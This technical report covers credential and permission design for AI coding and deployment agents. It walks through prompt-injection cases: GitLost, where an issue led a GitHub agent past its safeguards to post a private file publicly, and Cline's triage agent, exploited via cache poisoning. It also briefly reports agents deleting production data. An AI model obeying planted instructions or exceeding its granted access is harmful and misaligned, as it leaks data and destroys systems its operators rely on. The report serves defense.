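Some agents can't sign in this way. An agent on a developer's laptop usually has no build system to confirm its identity, and *Back to the Future* observes that running agents locally encourages storing static credentials in local files. Some outside services accept only a permanent key, and the booking company's email service might be one of them.

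### How long a stolen token remains useful

If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime $L$, the token stays valid for another $L/2$ on average. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days, or 2,160 times as long, for a 90-day token.

A token's lifetime matters even more when the token sits unnoticed in a log. If someone finds it a day after it was logged, a one-hour token will have expired, but a 90-day token logged at a random point in its life has an 89 in 90 chance of still being valid.

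The company may also notice the theft and revoke the token. If this happens after a time $D$ that is no longer than $L$, the thief has access until the token expires or the company revokes it, whichever comes first. The average is

$$D - \frac{D^2}{2L}$$

If the company takes longer than $L$ to react, revocation comes too late to matter and the average is again $L/2$.

| Time until the company revokes the token | Average access with a one-hour token | Average access with a 90-day token |
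|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 30 minutes | 23 hours 52 minutes |
| 30 days | 30 minutes | 25 days |
| Never | 30 minutes | 45 days |

A short lifetime is therefore most valuable to a company that is slow to notice thefts. A company that always reacted within ten minutes would gain almost nothing from it, but few companies can count on reacting that fast. Revocation can also fail to take effect immediately. Some services check only a token's signature and dates, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

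The averages apply only if the theft happens at a random moment. An attacker who steals the token as soon as the platform issues it can use it for the full hour. The averages also don't apply to an attacker who controls the agent itself. The agent can request a new token each time the old one expires, so the attacker has access for as long as the agent runs.

Refresh tokens can undo the benefit of short-lived credentials. They last longer than access tokens, and a program can exchange them for new ones, so a thief who takes a refresh token can keep obtaining access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend extra protection when software uses refresh tokens, such as accepting them only from registered devices. With federation, the deployment job doesn't need a refresh token because it can prove its identity again to get a new access token.

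Another defense is to make a stolen token useless without a matching private key. *Back to the Future* recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a private key held by the program that requested it. The program has to prove with each request that it has the key. This works well against tokens copied from a log, but not against an attacker who controls the program.

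An agent can do serious damage within thirty minutes. The PocketOS agent erased a production volume in nine seconds, and a one-hour token with the same scope would have allowed the same deletion. A short lifetime mainly limits later misuse of a stolen token, so a narrow scope is still needed to restrict what any holder, including the agent itself, can do with it.

### What a credential broker protects

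When a service accepts only a permanent key, the company can keep the key from the agent by using a credential broker, a program outside the agent that holds the key and adds it to permitted requests. GitHub, for example, holds its agents' credentials for calling a model in a proxy.

Suppose the booking company's email service requires a permanent key. To save a draft announcement, the content agent sends the broker a request without the key. The broker checks that the request comes from the content agent and that this agent may save drafts. It then adds the key, forwards the request to the email service and returns the response.

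The agent never has the key, so it can't print the key in a log, save it in the repository or reveal it after a prompt injection. When the run ends, the agent has nothing that an attacker could use elsewhere. The company can also replace the key without changing the agent, or cut off only the content agent, even though the email service offers just one key for everyone.

The broker must attach a key only to requests for the service that issued it, or an agent could have the key sent to an outside address. It must also identify the agent reliably, or any program on the same machine could use the broker. Because the broker holds many secrets, an attacker gains more by breaking into it than by breaking into any single agent.

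A broker prevents a running agent from misusing its access only if it restricts the agent's requests, for example by allowing it to draft emails but not send them. If the broker forwards every kind of email request, a hijacked content agent can write to every customer without ever seeing the key.

### Jake Gold's case for production secrets

In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) argues that hiding secrets is overrated. Gold, an infrastructure engineer who has worked at Google and Docker, gives coding agents access to keys for production servers, login tokens for AI services and an email password. Gold keeps the secrets in a vault, a program that stores them securely. Commands fetch them by name while running, so the values generally stay out of the text the model reads.

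This vault offers less protection than a broker. Gold acknowledges that the agents can read the secrets directly if they need to, though they tend to be careful about it. A compromised agent could copy a secret and send it elsewhere.

Gold first argues that production access makes agents more productive. An agent with access can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked, which Gold would otherwise have to do. Gold also points out that companies give access to inexperienced colleagues, who might install malware or fall for a phishing email, and thinks the newest models are much harder to trick than older ones.

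Gold accepts that least privilege would be ideal, but thinks current controls get in the way too much. Gold calls it "silly" to treat hidden credentials as a cure for the biggest risk. An agent with full administrator access to a production server can destroy the system whether or not it has seen the key. Gold agrees that a proxy can limit access, simplify revocation and keep a record, but the proxy can't prevent that destruction if the agent still has administrator access.

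This last point is correct, and it is a good reason to put at least as much effort into limiting a credential's scope as into hiding it. It is a weaker reason to give agents broad access, because a company can let an agent read logs and deploy a fix without letting it erase the server.

The case also depends on conditions that many teams don't meet. Gold uses only the best models on a trusted codebase, and says opening an unknown GitHub project with this much access would be a "very bad idea". The booking company's planning agent reads issues that anyone can write. Even in Gold's setup, the agents read untrusted web pages and can communicate with the outside world, so an attack is still possible in theory.

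Better models make an attack or a mistake less likely, but they don't reduce the damage that a given permission allows. Gold still runs the agents in containers, partly because they sometimes delete files in the wrong folder, but doesn't expect the containers to stop a hijacked agent. One developer who can rebuild everything may reasonably accept this risk, but a company that holds other businesses' bookings has less freedom to do so because its customers would suffer much of the loss.

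A company can widen an agent's permissions later, but it can't always recover data that an agent has destroyed. That is a reason to start with tight controls, even though Gold may be right that assuming agents will always need them is a bet against continued improvement in the models.

### NIST's guidance and how binding it is

On September 15, 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published their final guidance on protecting tokens. Mascellino summarizes the main recommendations. Access and identity tokens should last no more than an hour, and services must reject expired ones. Every token must specify its audience, and services must reject any that doesn't. Nobody should write tokens to logs. Organizations should replace signing keys at least every 90 days for the most sensitive systems and within a year for others.

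Under the guidance, cloud providers protect the signing keys and issue tokens securely, while customers configure the services they use and review permissions (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*). The booking company would mostly have the customer's duties, and good security at its hosting platform can't make up for a rule that lets every job deploy.

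The guidance is voluntary. *Protecting Online Identity, Access Tokens* (gHale, 2026) explains that NIST wrote it in response to an executive order, mainly for federal agencies and their cloud providers. Words such as "must" describe what an organization has to do if it claims to follow the guidance. The December 2025 draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid adds that government policy, a contract or a grant can make the guidance compulsory. The booking company does not have to follow it unless, for example, it sells its software to an agency whose contract requires it.

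The guidance covers agents' use of signed tokens, but not the wider risks of giving agents access. Its main scope also excludes credentials without this kind of signature, such as the permanent API keys that many outside services require. A company could follow all of the guidance for its signed tokens and still leave an unrestricted API key in a file that its agents can read.

NIST is handling agent identity in a separate project, which is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration of how existing identity standards could work for agents and invited comments until April. Its questions were basic, such as how a company might identify its agents.

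NIST then began a series of blog posts based partly on those comments. The first, in August, covered common mistakes. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on October 27. NIST had announced it as a set of identity and authorization principles for agent systems that last. The tenets are nonbinding advice and less formal than the token guidance.

Standards for agents on the wider internet are also unsettled. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Several of its groups are working on the problem. One proposal for the logs is to name both the person and the agent in each token, which becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. Flanagan also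 asks how identifying an agent affects the people it acts for, since a record of its actions can reveal a good deal about them.

The booking company doesn't have to wait for these debates to end. According to NIST's August post, companies can already issue tokens as an agent needs them, each with a narrow scope and a specified audience. The standards still in development matter more for agents that work across several organizations, or for customers who send their own agents to book a room.

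## Permissions for agents that read issues and write code

Now that each agent has its own identity, the booking company can decide what each one may do with the company's code. The planning, coding and review agents all use the code repository, and some of the text they read there comes from strangers.

The company's table counts the code repository as one resource, but companies usually keep several repositories with different readers. Suppose the booking company has three. A public one holds the issues that hotel managers open. The other two are private to staff. One holds the application's code, and the other holds reports of security flaws.

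### Grants for the planning, coding and review agents

| Agent | Public issues | Application code | Security reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Read | Read | None |
| Coding | None | Read, and write to branches whose names begin with `agent/` | None |
| Review | None | Read | None |

The coding agent gets its tasks from the planning agent, so it doesn't need to read the issues. None of the three agents needs the security reports for everyday work. The migration agent also saves scripts alongside the application's code, so it gets the same limits as the coding agent but has its own branch prefix.

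The coding agent can't push changes directly to the main branch. Instead, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into main, which others can review first.

Changes to build workflow files and permission files need a named person's approval, because an agent that could edit either kind freely could widen its own access. Build workflow files tell the build system which commands to run, and those commands can use the build system's credentials. Permission files specify who must approve which changes. GitHub's *Security Architecture* gives a similar example of files to watch that also includes the scripts in a JavaScript project's package file, which can run commands when somebody installs the project.

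### Enforcing the grants on GitHub

GitHub, a widely used code host, has no single setting for all of this, so the company running the agents has to combine tokens, branch rules and code-owner review.

A token determines which repositories an agent can use and what it can do in them. GitHub lets a customer create one for selected repositories, with separate permissions for code, issues and pull requests. The planning agent's token can give it read-only access to two repositories, and the coding agent's token can give it read and write access to the application's code. But an agent with write access to a repository can write to any branch in it, including the main one, unless something else prevents that.

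A branch rule is a repository setting that restricts changes to every branch whose name matches a pattern. One rule can stop the coding agent's account from changing any branch outside `agent/`. Another can require an approved pull request for every change to the main branch. That rule should also cancel an approval when new changes arrive, because otherwise the coding agent could get a harmless version approved and then replace it.

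The company can protect individual files with code-owner review. A file in the repository assigns owners to paths, and a branch rule blocks any pull request that changes an owned path until one of its owners approves. The owner file also needs an owner. Otherwise, an agent could propose removing the owner of the build workflows, and any reviewer could approve the change.

Changes to the files that limit agents should require approval from a named person, because GitHub's own AI reviewer can now approve pull requests, according to the company's *Copilot code review* announcement. A second agent shouldn't be able to approve these changes, even if it reviews code well.

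Code-owner review also comes too late for build workflows. It takes effect at the merge, but a build system may run a branch's workflow file as soon as somebody pushes the branch, so an edited workflow could use the build system's secrets before a code owner has seen the edit. The company has to block the edit at the push. GitHub requires a separate token permission for changing workflow files, and the coding agent's token should lack it. The agent can still suggest an edit in a comment for a person to make.

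### Where administrator exceptions undo the rules

Administrators can get around most of these controls. GitHub's older kind of branch rule exempts them unless the company turns the exemption off, and the newer kind has a list of accounts that may bypass it. Companies keep these exceptions for good reasons, such as repairing the live service at night when nobody is available to approve a change.

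The exceptions become dangerous when an agent can use them. If a developer with administrator rights runs the coding agent under their own login, the agent can push to the main branch even though the settings page still shows the rules in place. According to the newspaper, Kiro had this kind of borrowed access at Amazon.

Exceptions for programs are easier to forget. Suppose a company adds a small release program's account to the bypass list so the program can update the version number on the main branch. Any agent that can read that account's token, or get the program to save text the agent chose, can then get around the rule.

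The bypass list should therefore contain a few people and no account that an agent uses or controls. If the release program has to change the main branch, it can open a pull request too. The company should also log every bypass, since an administrator can always change the rules.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, step by step

A coding agent that follows all these rules can still open fifty pointless pull requests, because its token permits it. A stricter design gives the agent no write access and uses staged writes for everything.

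GitHub Agentic Workflows, the most fully documented example, is an open-source tool that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's automation system. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), it became generally available to every repository on GitHub's website on October 28, 2026, after a public preview. A developer describes a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description and its settings into an ordinary Actions workflow.

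Running an agent in an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow is risky. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in a job normally shares the same access, so an agent could read secrets, interfere with other tools and contact any address. The designers therefore assume that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't.

If the booking company used this tool for the waiting list, the work would go like this:

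1. The compiler checks the workflow's settings. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects a workflow that gives the agent permission to write.
2. The system cleans up the text that triggered the run. It disables mentions of other users, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts very long text.
3. The coding agent starts in an isolated container. It can read the repository but not change it, and a firewall limits the addresses it can contact. Credential brokers outside the container hold the keys for the model and the tools.
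4. The agent writes the code and requests a pull request. A program checks the form of the request and records it in a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
5. The agent stops. The system saves the file as an artifact, the stored output of a job, and a threat-detection job examines it.
6. If the artifact passes, another job, with permission to open pull requests, runs a fixed series of checks and applies the change.

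The cleanup in the second step cannot remove a prompt injection written in plain English, so the design relies on limiting what a hijacked agent can do.

The fixed checks are ordinary code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets their order. The first check confirms that the request has a permitted type and the right form. The next counts the requests, and others clean the text, remove links to unapproved sites and confirm the target repository. The job may contact GitHub only after these checks. If the company allows one pull request per run and a hijacked agent asks for fifty, the job rejects all fifty instead of accepting the first.

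These checks cannot determine whether code is correct or a comment is appropriate. According to the specification, an agent can still produce plausible but unsuitable content within its limits. The threat-detection job is meant to catch some of this by having a second model check the agent's output for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations. The second model has no write access and can only return a pass or a fail. But it reads text that a hijacked agent may have written, so a prompt injection could compromise it too.

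The detection job can also fail to run properly. GitHub's *Security Architecture* requires a safe verdict before any write, but another mode only warns. GitHub's *feat* (2026), the public record of a change to the tool's code, includes a run in which detection produced no result and the workflow still opened a pull request, with a notice that it needed manual review. The warning mode is tolerable for pull requests, which do nothing until somebody merges them, but it would be a poor setting for public comments.

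The same difference can guide when to require human approval. Rojas notes that a workflow's author can require a reviewer before the write job runs. The booking company can skip this for pull requests, because a person already has to approve the merge. A public comment needs approval before it is posted, because it takes effect immediately and deleting it doesn't help if somebody has copied it.

These protections apply only to writes that go through the staged route. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a developer adds a custom job with a write token, that job can write without going through the checks.

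A weakness in another tool, Anthropic's Claude Code running in GitHub Actions, shows why secrets should be kept away from the agent. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent could read the workflow's model key, and possibly other credentials, from the system's record of its running process. Anthropic blocked access to those records. GitHub's design aims to keep all such credentials out of the agent's container.

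### What each layer guarantees if another fails

GitHub divides the design into three layers. The substrate is the virtual machine with its containers, firewall and brokers. It keeps the parts separate even if a hijacked agent runs arbitrary code inside its container. The configuration sets which parts exist, how they connect and which token each one gets. The plan divides the work into stages and controls what passes from one stage to the next.

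| If this fails | For example | Still in place | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | A flaw in the container software lets the agent out | The write token, which is in a separate job, and that job's checks | Protection of any secrets on the agent's machine, and possibly more |
| Configuration | A developer supplies a token that covers too many repositories | The containers, and the checks on writes | Limits on what the agent can read |
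| Plan | The author sets no sensible limit on comments | The containers, and the agent's read-only access | Limits on what the write job will apply, up to what its own token allows |

For the first row, GitHub warns that if the substrate fails, the guarantees of the other layers may not hold. The separate write job is a reason to expect less damage, but GitHub does not promise that. Rojas reports that agents can now also run inside very small virtual machines, which add another barrier for a hijacked agent to break through.

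The second row is the most likely to matter, because a mistake in a settings file can happen without an attacker or a software flaw. The compiler catches some mistakes, such as a write permission in the agent's job, but it cannot determine which repositories a job needs. GitHub states that the plan, too, offers no protection against permissions that somebody assigned wrongly when creating a token.

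The configuration also depends on the branch rules described earlier. Anyone who can change a workflow's source file can remove its limits, and the specification relies on branch protection, code review and signed commits to prevent that. If the booking company's coding agent could edit these files, it could weaken its own restrictions before its next run.

### GitLost

In July 2026, researchers showed what happens when a token covers too much. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes a test by the security firm Noma of an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The workflow had three permissions:

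- It could read the title and text of an issue in a public repository.
- It could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.
- It could post a public comment on the issue.

In a test by Noma, an issue from someone with no access to the organization led the agent to read a file in a private repository and post the contents as a public comment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma used its own repositories, so no customer lost data.

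The agent was a confused deputy because it could read private files that the outsider could not. The attack did not require the agent to hold a secret or write directly to GitHub. One comment on an issue in the workflow's own repository falls within ordinary limits on the type, number and target of an agent's actions. The file was a README, which describes a project and normally contains no credentials for a filter to find. GitHub also had safeguards meant to stop the model from following such a request, but Levi got past them.

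Expert Insights attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a safeguard that an attacker could get past with the right wording. This is fair, because the tool doesn't give an agent access to other private repositories by default. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* explains that somebody has to supply an extra token first.

But the tool makes the mistake easy. Once the token is in place, the agent can read every repository the token covers unless the author sets a narrower list. The write job, by contrast, cannot write to other repositories until the author names them. Working across several repositories is also a normal use of the tool. GitHub (2026) quoted a customer at the car retailer Carvana praising this use when it announced the public preview in June.

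This combination of permissions wasn't new. In May 2025, BeyondMachines (2025) reported that Invariant Labs had found a similar leak through GitHub's MCP connection, which involved different software but much the same permissions. BeyondMachines advised users to limit an assistant to the repositories it needs.

### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the vulnerability before publishing its findings, and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that GitHub knew they would be published. Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing tokens between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the warning when the article was published and didn't answer questions from The Register, a technology news site.

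Callahan (2026) later wrote in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable setup but had not issued a security advisory. This claim comes from a minor news site, so it needs some caution.

The tool itself now has default protections against moving private data to public places. GitHub had promised in March, before Noma's report, to add controls based on whether a repository is public or private. The code change of July 12, six days after the report, lets an author turn off the default protections for a workflow that needs to move data this way. The compiler's strict mode prevents authors from turning them all off at once but still allows exceptions for named tools. GitLost doesn't appear in the record of the change, so the change may simply be part of the earlier plan.

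In public repositories, GitHub also now lets agents read only content that meets a minimum level of trust, which depends partly on who wrote it. In GitHub's example of automated repository maintenance, a trusted member can raise an item to that level by reacting to it. At the booking company, the planning agent wouldn't see the hotel manager's issue until an employee had approved it. This keeps out most planted text, though an employee who skims a long issue could still approve an instruction hidden in it.

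### Limiting what an agent reads by where its output can go

Noma's advice includes giving agents minimal permissions and limiting what they can post publicly. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who suggests treating every private repository an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

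That is too pessimistic for an agent whose output stays private. The company can turn the point into a rule: an agent may read a source only if everyone who can see the agent's output may also read that source. If $P(x)$ is the set of people who can see $x$, then for every source $s$ the agent can read and every place $o$ its output can go,

$$P(o) \subseteq P(s)$$

In the GitLost workflow, the output was a public comment, so $P(o)$ was everyone. The condition failed because only a small fraction of those people could read the private repository. Removing either permission would have prevented this.

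The coding agent satisfies the rule because it reads the application's code and its pull requests go to the same private repository. If the company also let it read the security reports, whether it still satisfied the rule would depend on who can see the pull requests. For example, if a contractor works on the application but isn't allowed to see unfixed flaws, the agent could reveal a flaw to the contractor in a pull request, even though both repositories are private.

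The planning agent is harder to restrict because it reads private code to divide up the work, and hotel managers expect an answer on their public issues. The company could give the agent a short list of fixed replies, such as "accepted", "planned" and "released", and have an ordinary program post the one it picks. A choice among three replies conveys less than two bits of information, so a hijacked agent couldn't publish a file this way. A person can write longer answers.

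The list of places where private data can leak has to include less obvious ones. An agent that can send requests to any website can send private code there too, so GitHub's firewall matters for secrecy as well as safety. Logs belong on the list if outsiders can read them, and so do web addresses in the agent's text, because a link can carry data to the site it points to.

Filters for secrets are useful, but they don't replace restricting agents' permissions. GitHub (2025) introduced one that looks for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. Such a filter would miss customer names, unreleased plans and descriptions of security flaws, because they don't look like credentials.

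### What these limits cost

The specification warns that manual approval creates bottlenecks that can defeat the purpose of automation. In GitHub's July change, after an agent had addressed the review comments, the automatic checks could not run until a person approved them. The change still merged the same day, but a small company with one suitable approver could wait much longer. The booking company can limit the delay by requiring named approvers only for build workflows and permission files, which change rarely, and letting any developer approve ordinary code.

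Isolation makes setup harder. A coding agent needs compilers and other tools that the build machine already has, and many agents break in a bare container. GitHub chose not to reinstall everything inside the container, because this would duplicate existing setup and require more openings in the firewall. Instead, its tool gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders. This saves work, but the agent can see any folder missing from the hidden list. If the booking company ran the tool on its own machines, it would have to make sure that no visible folder contained credentials.

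Network limits cause failures that can be tedious to diagnose. In one test run in the July record, the firewall blocked a Go package server and the build step failed, probably for that reason. The developer can add the server's address to the permitted list, but each new address is another place where output could go. The company should therefore prefer a package registry that it controls to general web access. The booking company's coding agent doesn't need a package server on its permitted list, because the build system fetches its packages.

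The extra checks also cost money because threat detection requires a second model run for each task. Rojas reports that the tool limits spending to $10 per run by default.

The pressure to loosen the limits is greatest when a task spans several repositories. If a change to the application also requires a change to a shared library, the coding agent has to read both repositories, and the quickest solution is a token for every repository. Rojas mentions that GitHub has added enclaves, isolated areas meant to prevent leaks in such workflows. A token for only the two repositories is a simpler first step, and the agent can open a separate pull request in each. If one of them is public, the company can split the task into two runs so that the one writing to the public repository never reads the private one. A developer then has to write the public run's instructions, which takes longer but lets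 them leave out anything private.

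## Permissions for building, publishing and deploying software

After a person approves the coding agent's pull request, a pipeline (a chain of automatic jobs) turns the code into a running service. Many pipelines use one set of credentials from start to finish. That merges four powers, which the booking company should give to different holders:

| Power | What it allows | Holder at the booking company |
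|---|---|---|
| Running untrusted code in a build | Running any program on a build machine | Test jobs without secrets |
| Signing or publishing a package | Sending code to everyone who installs the package | One publishing job |
| Starting a release | Choosing which version customers use | The deployment agent, for approved builds only |
| Changing the hosting setup | Deleting servers, redirecting web addresses, replacing credentials | Two named administrators |

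A test job runs the coding agent's code and the libraries that code uses, so the company should assume that a stranger can run commands in any test job. Version 12 of npm, GitHub's package manager for JavaScript, turns off packages' install scripts by default, but the tests still run the libraries themselves.

Publishing can reach further than deploying. Suppose the company also offers a small booking calendar on npm, which hotels add to their own websites. A bad version would run on computers that the company doesn't control.

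The hosting setup includes the servers, the storage and the credentials that the application uses. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club did their damage because they could change this setup, and so did Kiro at Amazon, if the newspaper's account is right. The deployment agent only needs to change which build is running. If the hosting platform offers no token limited to that action, a separate release program should hold the broader token and accept only a few fixed requests from the agent.

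### Releasing only approved builds

A name such as "latest" is a poor basis for approval, because somebody can attach it to a different build afterward. A digest is safer. It is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. The booking company can use it like this:

1. After a merge, a job builds the application from the main branch. The publishing job saves the build in the company's package registry and records its digest.
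2. The build runs in staging. A person looks at the results and approves that digest for production.
3. The deployment agent asks the release program to release the digest.
4. The release program runs a policy check, a test by ordinary code outside the model. It looks for the digest in the list of approvals, downloads the build and calculates the digest again. It refuses the release unless everything matches.
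5. The agent watches the failure rate and response times, which it can read but not change.
6. If something looks wrong, the agent asks for a rollback, a return to an earlier build. The program accepts only builds that have already run in production.

A deployment agent that can release only approved builds can't give customers unapproved code, even if it is hijacked. It could still release an approved build at a bad time, switch back and forth between two builds, or roll back to one with a known security flaw. The company can limit releases per hour and remove flawed builds from the rollback list.

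The digest shows only that the file is the one the person approved. If malicious code got into the file during the build, the digest will still match.

### Approval rules for a release

On GitHub, a company can enforce the approval with an environment, a named target such as "production" that has its own secrets and rules. A job that uses the environment waits for a reviewer to approve it. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job can read the environment's secrets only after that approval, so an unapproved job never gets the production credential.

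GitHub allows up to six people or teams as reviewers for a deployment, but only one has to approve, so a longer list makes approval faster without making the release safer. GitHub can also stop the user who started a deployment from approving it, but this rule applies only to the account that started it. If a developer tells the deployment agent to release something and the agent uses its own account, the same developer can approve the release. A company that wants two people involved therefore has to record who requested each release, so that someone else can be required to approve it.

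GitHub offers required reviewers for private repositories only on its Enterprise plan. The booking company's code is private, so on a cheaper plan the company would have to build the approval into its release program.

The company should also control who can start a release job. In June, GitHub (2026) added central rules for this, which it checks before a run starts. In an example from its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) lets only maintainers start workflows by hand, so other people with write access can't start a release. The booking company could let the deployment agent start release jobs, but not the coding agent. In the same roadmap, GitHub also planned to tie each secret to a specific branch, environment or workflow.

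### Publishing without a stored token

The company could publish the booking calendar using an npm token stored in the repository's secrets. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token by using OpenID Connect federation. The package's owner registers one repository and one workflow file with npm, which then accepts new versions from that workflow. Each run gets its own short-lived token.

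Setting up trusted publishing doesn't disable older tokens, which keep working until the owner tells npm to refuse them. Trusted publishing also doesn't yet work on runners (the machines that carry out jobs) that a company operates itself. A company that uses its own runners would have to move its publishing job to a hosted runner or keep a stored token.

The owner can further limit the workflow to staged publishing, a form of staged write. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that the workflow uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. The workflow's token isn't valid for the approval, so a hijacked workflow can't approve what it uploaded. For workflows registered since September 3, 2026, npm allows staged publishing by default, and the owner decides whether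 to also allow direct publishing.

The approval is only as reliable as the check that precedes it. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes how the maintainer of one open-source project checks that the staged package is legitimate before approving it, and can still abandon the release.

### How one job can act through another

According to GitHub, each job on its own runners starts in a fresh virtual machine. One job can still affect what another does, even when the two have different permissions.

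The least visible connection between jobs is the shared cache, which usually holds downloaded libraries. Each entry has a key, and a job that calculates the same key gets the same files. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that sharing depends on the branch or tag, "not on the identity of the workflow or job". A job with no secrets can therefore share a cache with a job that can publish.

The cache key often includes a digest of the lock file, which lists exact library versions. A matching key doesn't show that the cached libraries are safe, because the digest covers only the list. GitHub's *cache action usage* warns that cache contents are "not signed or verified". If a test job can save files under the key that the release job will look up, it can supply code that the release job runs. Its effective authority then includes everything the release job can do.

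Access to a cache also depends on its provider. Depot, which offers its own runners and cache for GitHub jobs, let all repositories in an organization read each other's cache entries until September 2025, according to its *GitHub Actions cache is now scoped by repository* (2025).

Shared runners connect test and release jobs more directly. If the booking company runs jobs on its own machine without wiping it between them, a test job can leave a program running that later reads the release job's credentials. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, recommends destroying the runner's environment after each job.

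Artifacts can also carry malicious code from one job to another. A release job that takes its build from a test job will publish anything that a malicious library added to that build during the tests. The build for release should come from a separate job that uses only reviewed code from the main branch.

The simplest protection is for the release job to skip the cache and download everything again, which adds a few minutes to the build. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* advises against caching in release workflows, and npm's sample release workflow turns it off.

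### The Cline release of February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers added another agent, based on Claude, to triage (sort and answer) the issues in their repository. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and the researcher who found the flaw, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describe what this triage agent could do:

- Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue.
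- It could run commands, read and edit files, and fetch web pages.
- Its GitHub token let it read the code and write on issues, but not push code.
- Its job held no publishing tokens. The only secret directly exposed was the key for the Claude model.
- Its job could add entries to the main branch's cache.

The first four permissions were stated in the workflow file or followed from it. The last did not depend on the file, because GitHub let any job on the main branch write to the cache, even if its workflow didn't mention caching.

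A nightly job that published a test version of Cline restored its libraries from the same cache. It also held publishing tokens for npm and for the two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. A prompt injection in an issue's title could therefore lead the triage agent to run a stranger's code, which could alter the cache. The nightly job could then run the altered files with access to the tokens.

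Cline protected its production releases better than its nightly ones, by not using the cache and by requiring a maintainer's approval. But anyone with a nightly token could publish a production version without going through the protected workflow. This was possible because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher instead of a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both versions.

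Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach Cline before publishing the details on February 9. Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing the exposed credentials, but its developers deleted the wrong npm token. They checked npm's management page for their organization, which showed no active tokens because it didn't display the exposed one. The next day, Khan forwarded a message from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

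At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the right token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft observed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline rates the harm as low, which is fair, but somebody could have used the same token to publish a far more harmful script.

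Cline's fixes closely match the permissions involved. It removed the triage agent and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm through OpenID Connect, without long-lived tokens. To confirm that a credential has been revoked, it now tests the credential instead of relying on a dashboard. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

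Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package with its own credentials. Cline's post-mortem doesn't list that change. It would still matter, because a nightly workflow registered for the main package can publish to it without a stored token.

A missing attestation could also have warned users. An attestation is a signed record of where and how a package was built, and trusted publishing from a public repository adds one. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that version 2.3.0 had none, and suggests that installation tools should be able to block a version that lacks an attestation when earlier versions had one.

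Nobody has publicly confirmed how the publisher got the token. Cline's post-mortem explains how the flaw could have exposed it but includes no record of the theft. Khan found that nightly runs from January 31 to February 3 had failed in a way typical of an altered cache. Khan calls the triage agent the most obvious way in, but says it may not have been the one used.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes with high confidence that an unknown account took the token and published version 2.3.0. The account had opened an issue on January 28 that was later deleted, and Bargury recovered it from public archives. It contained a prompt injection modeled on one that Khan had tested in a public copy of the repository. The issue is good evidence of an attempt, but Bargury couldn't recover all the deleted files and shows no direct link between the account and the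 publication 20 days later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* qualifies this part of the story with "reportedly".

### TanStack and the limits of trusted publishing

If npm had stopped accepting Cline's old tokens by February 17, the stolen one would have been useless. But trusted publishing wouldn't stop malicious code already running in the release job, as happened three months later at TanStack, which makes open-source JavaScript libraries.

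Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the TanStack attack to a job that ran outsiders' code to measure how their pull requests affected the size of the software. The job's author had tried to isolate it by giving it read-only access to the repository, but that setting didn't cover the cache, which uses a different token. On May 11, 2026, an outsider's code altered the cache. After a routine merge, the release job restored the altered files, and the malicious code obtained that job's temporary token and used it to publish directly to npm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

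The tests had failed, so the job's own publishing step never ran. npm accepted the packages anyway, because the token belonged to the registered workflow. Linsley points out that any code in such a workflow can obtain a publishing token.

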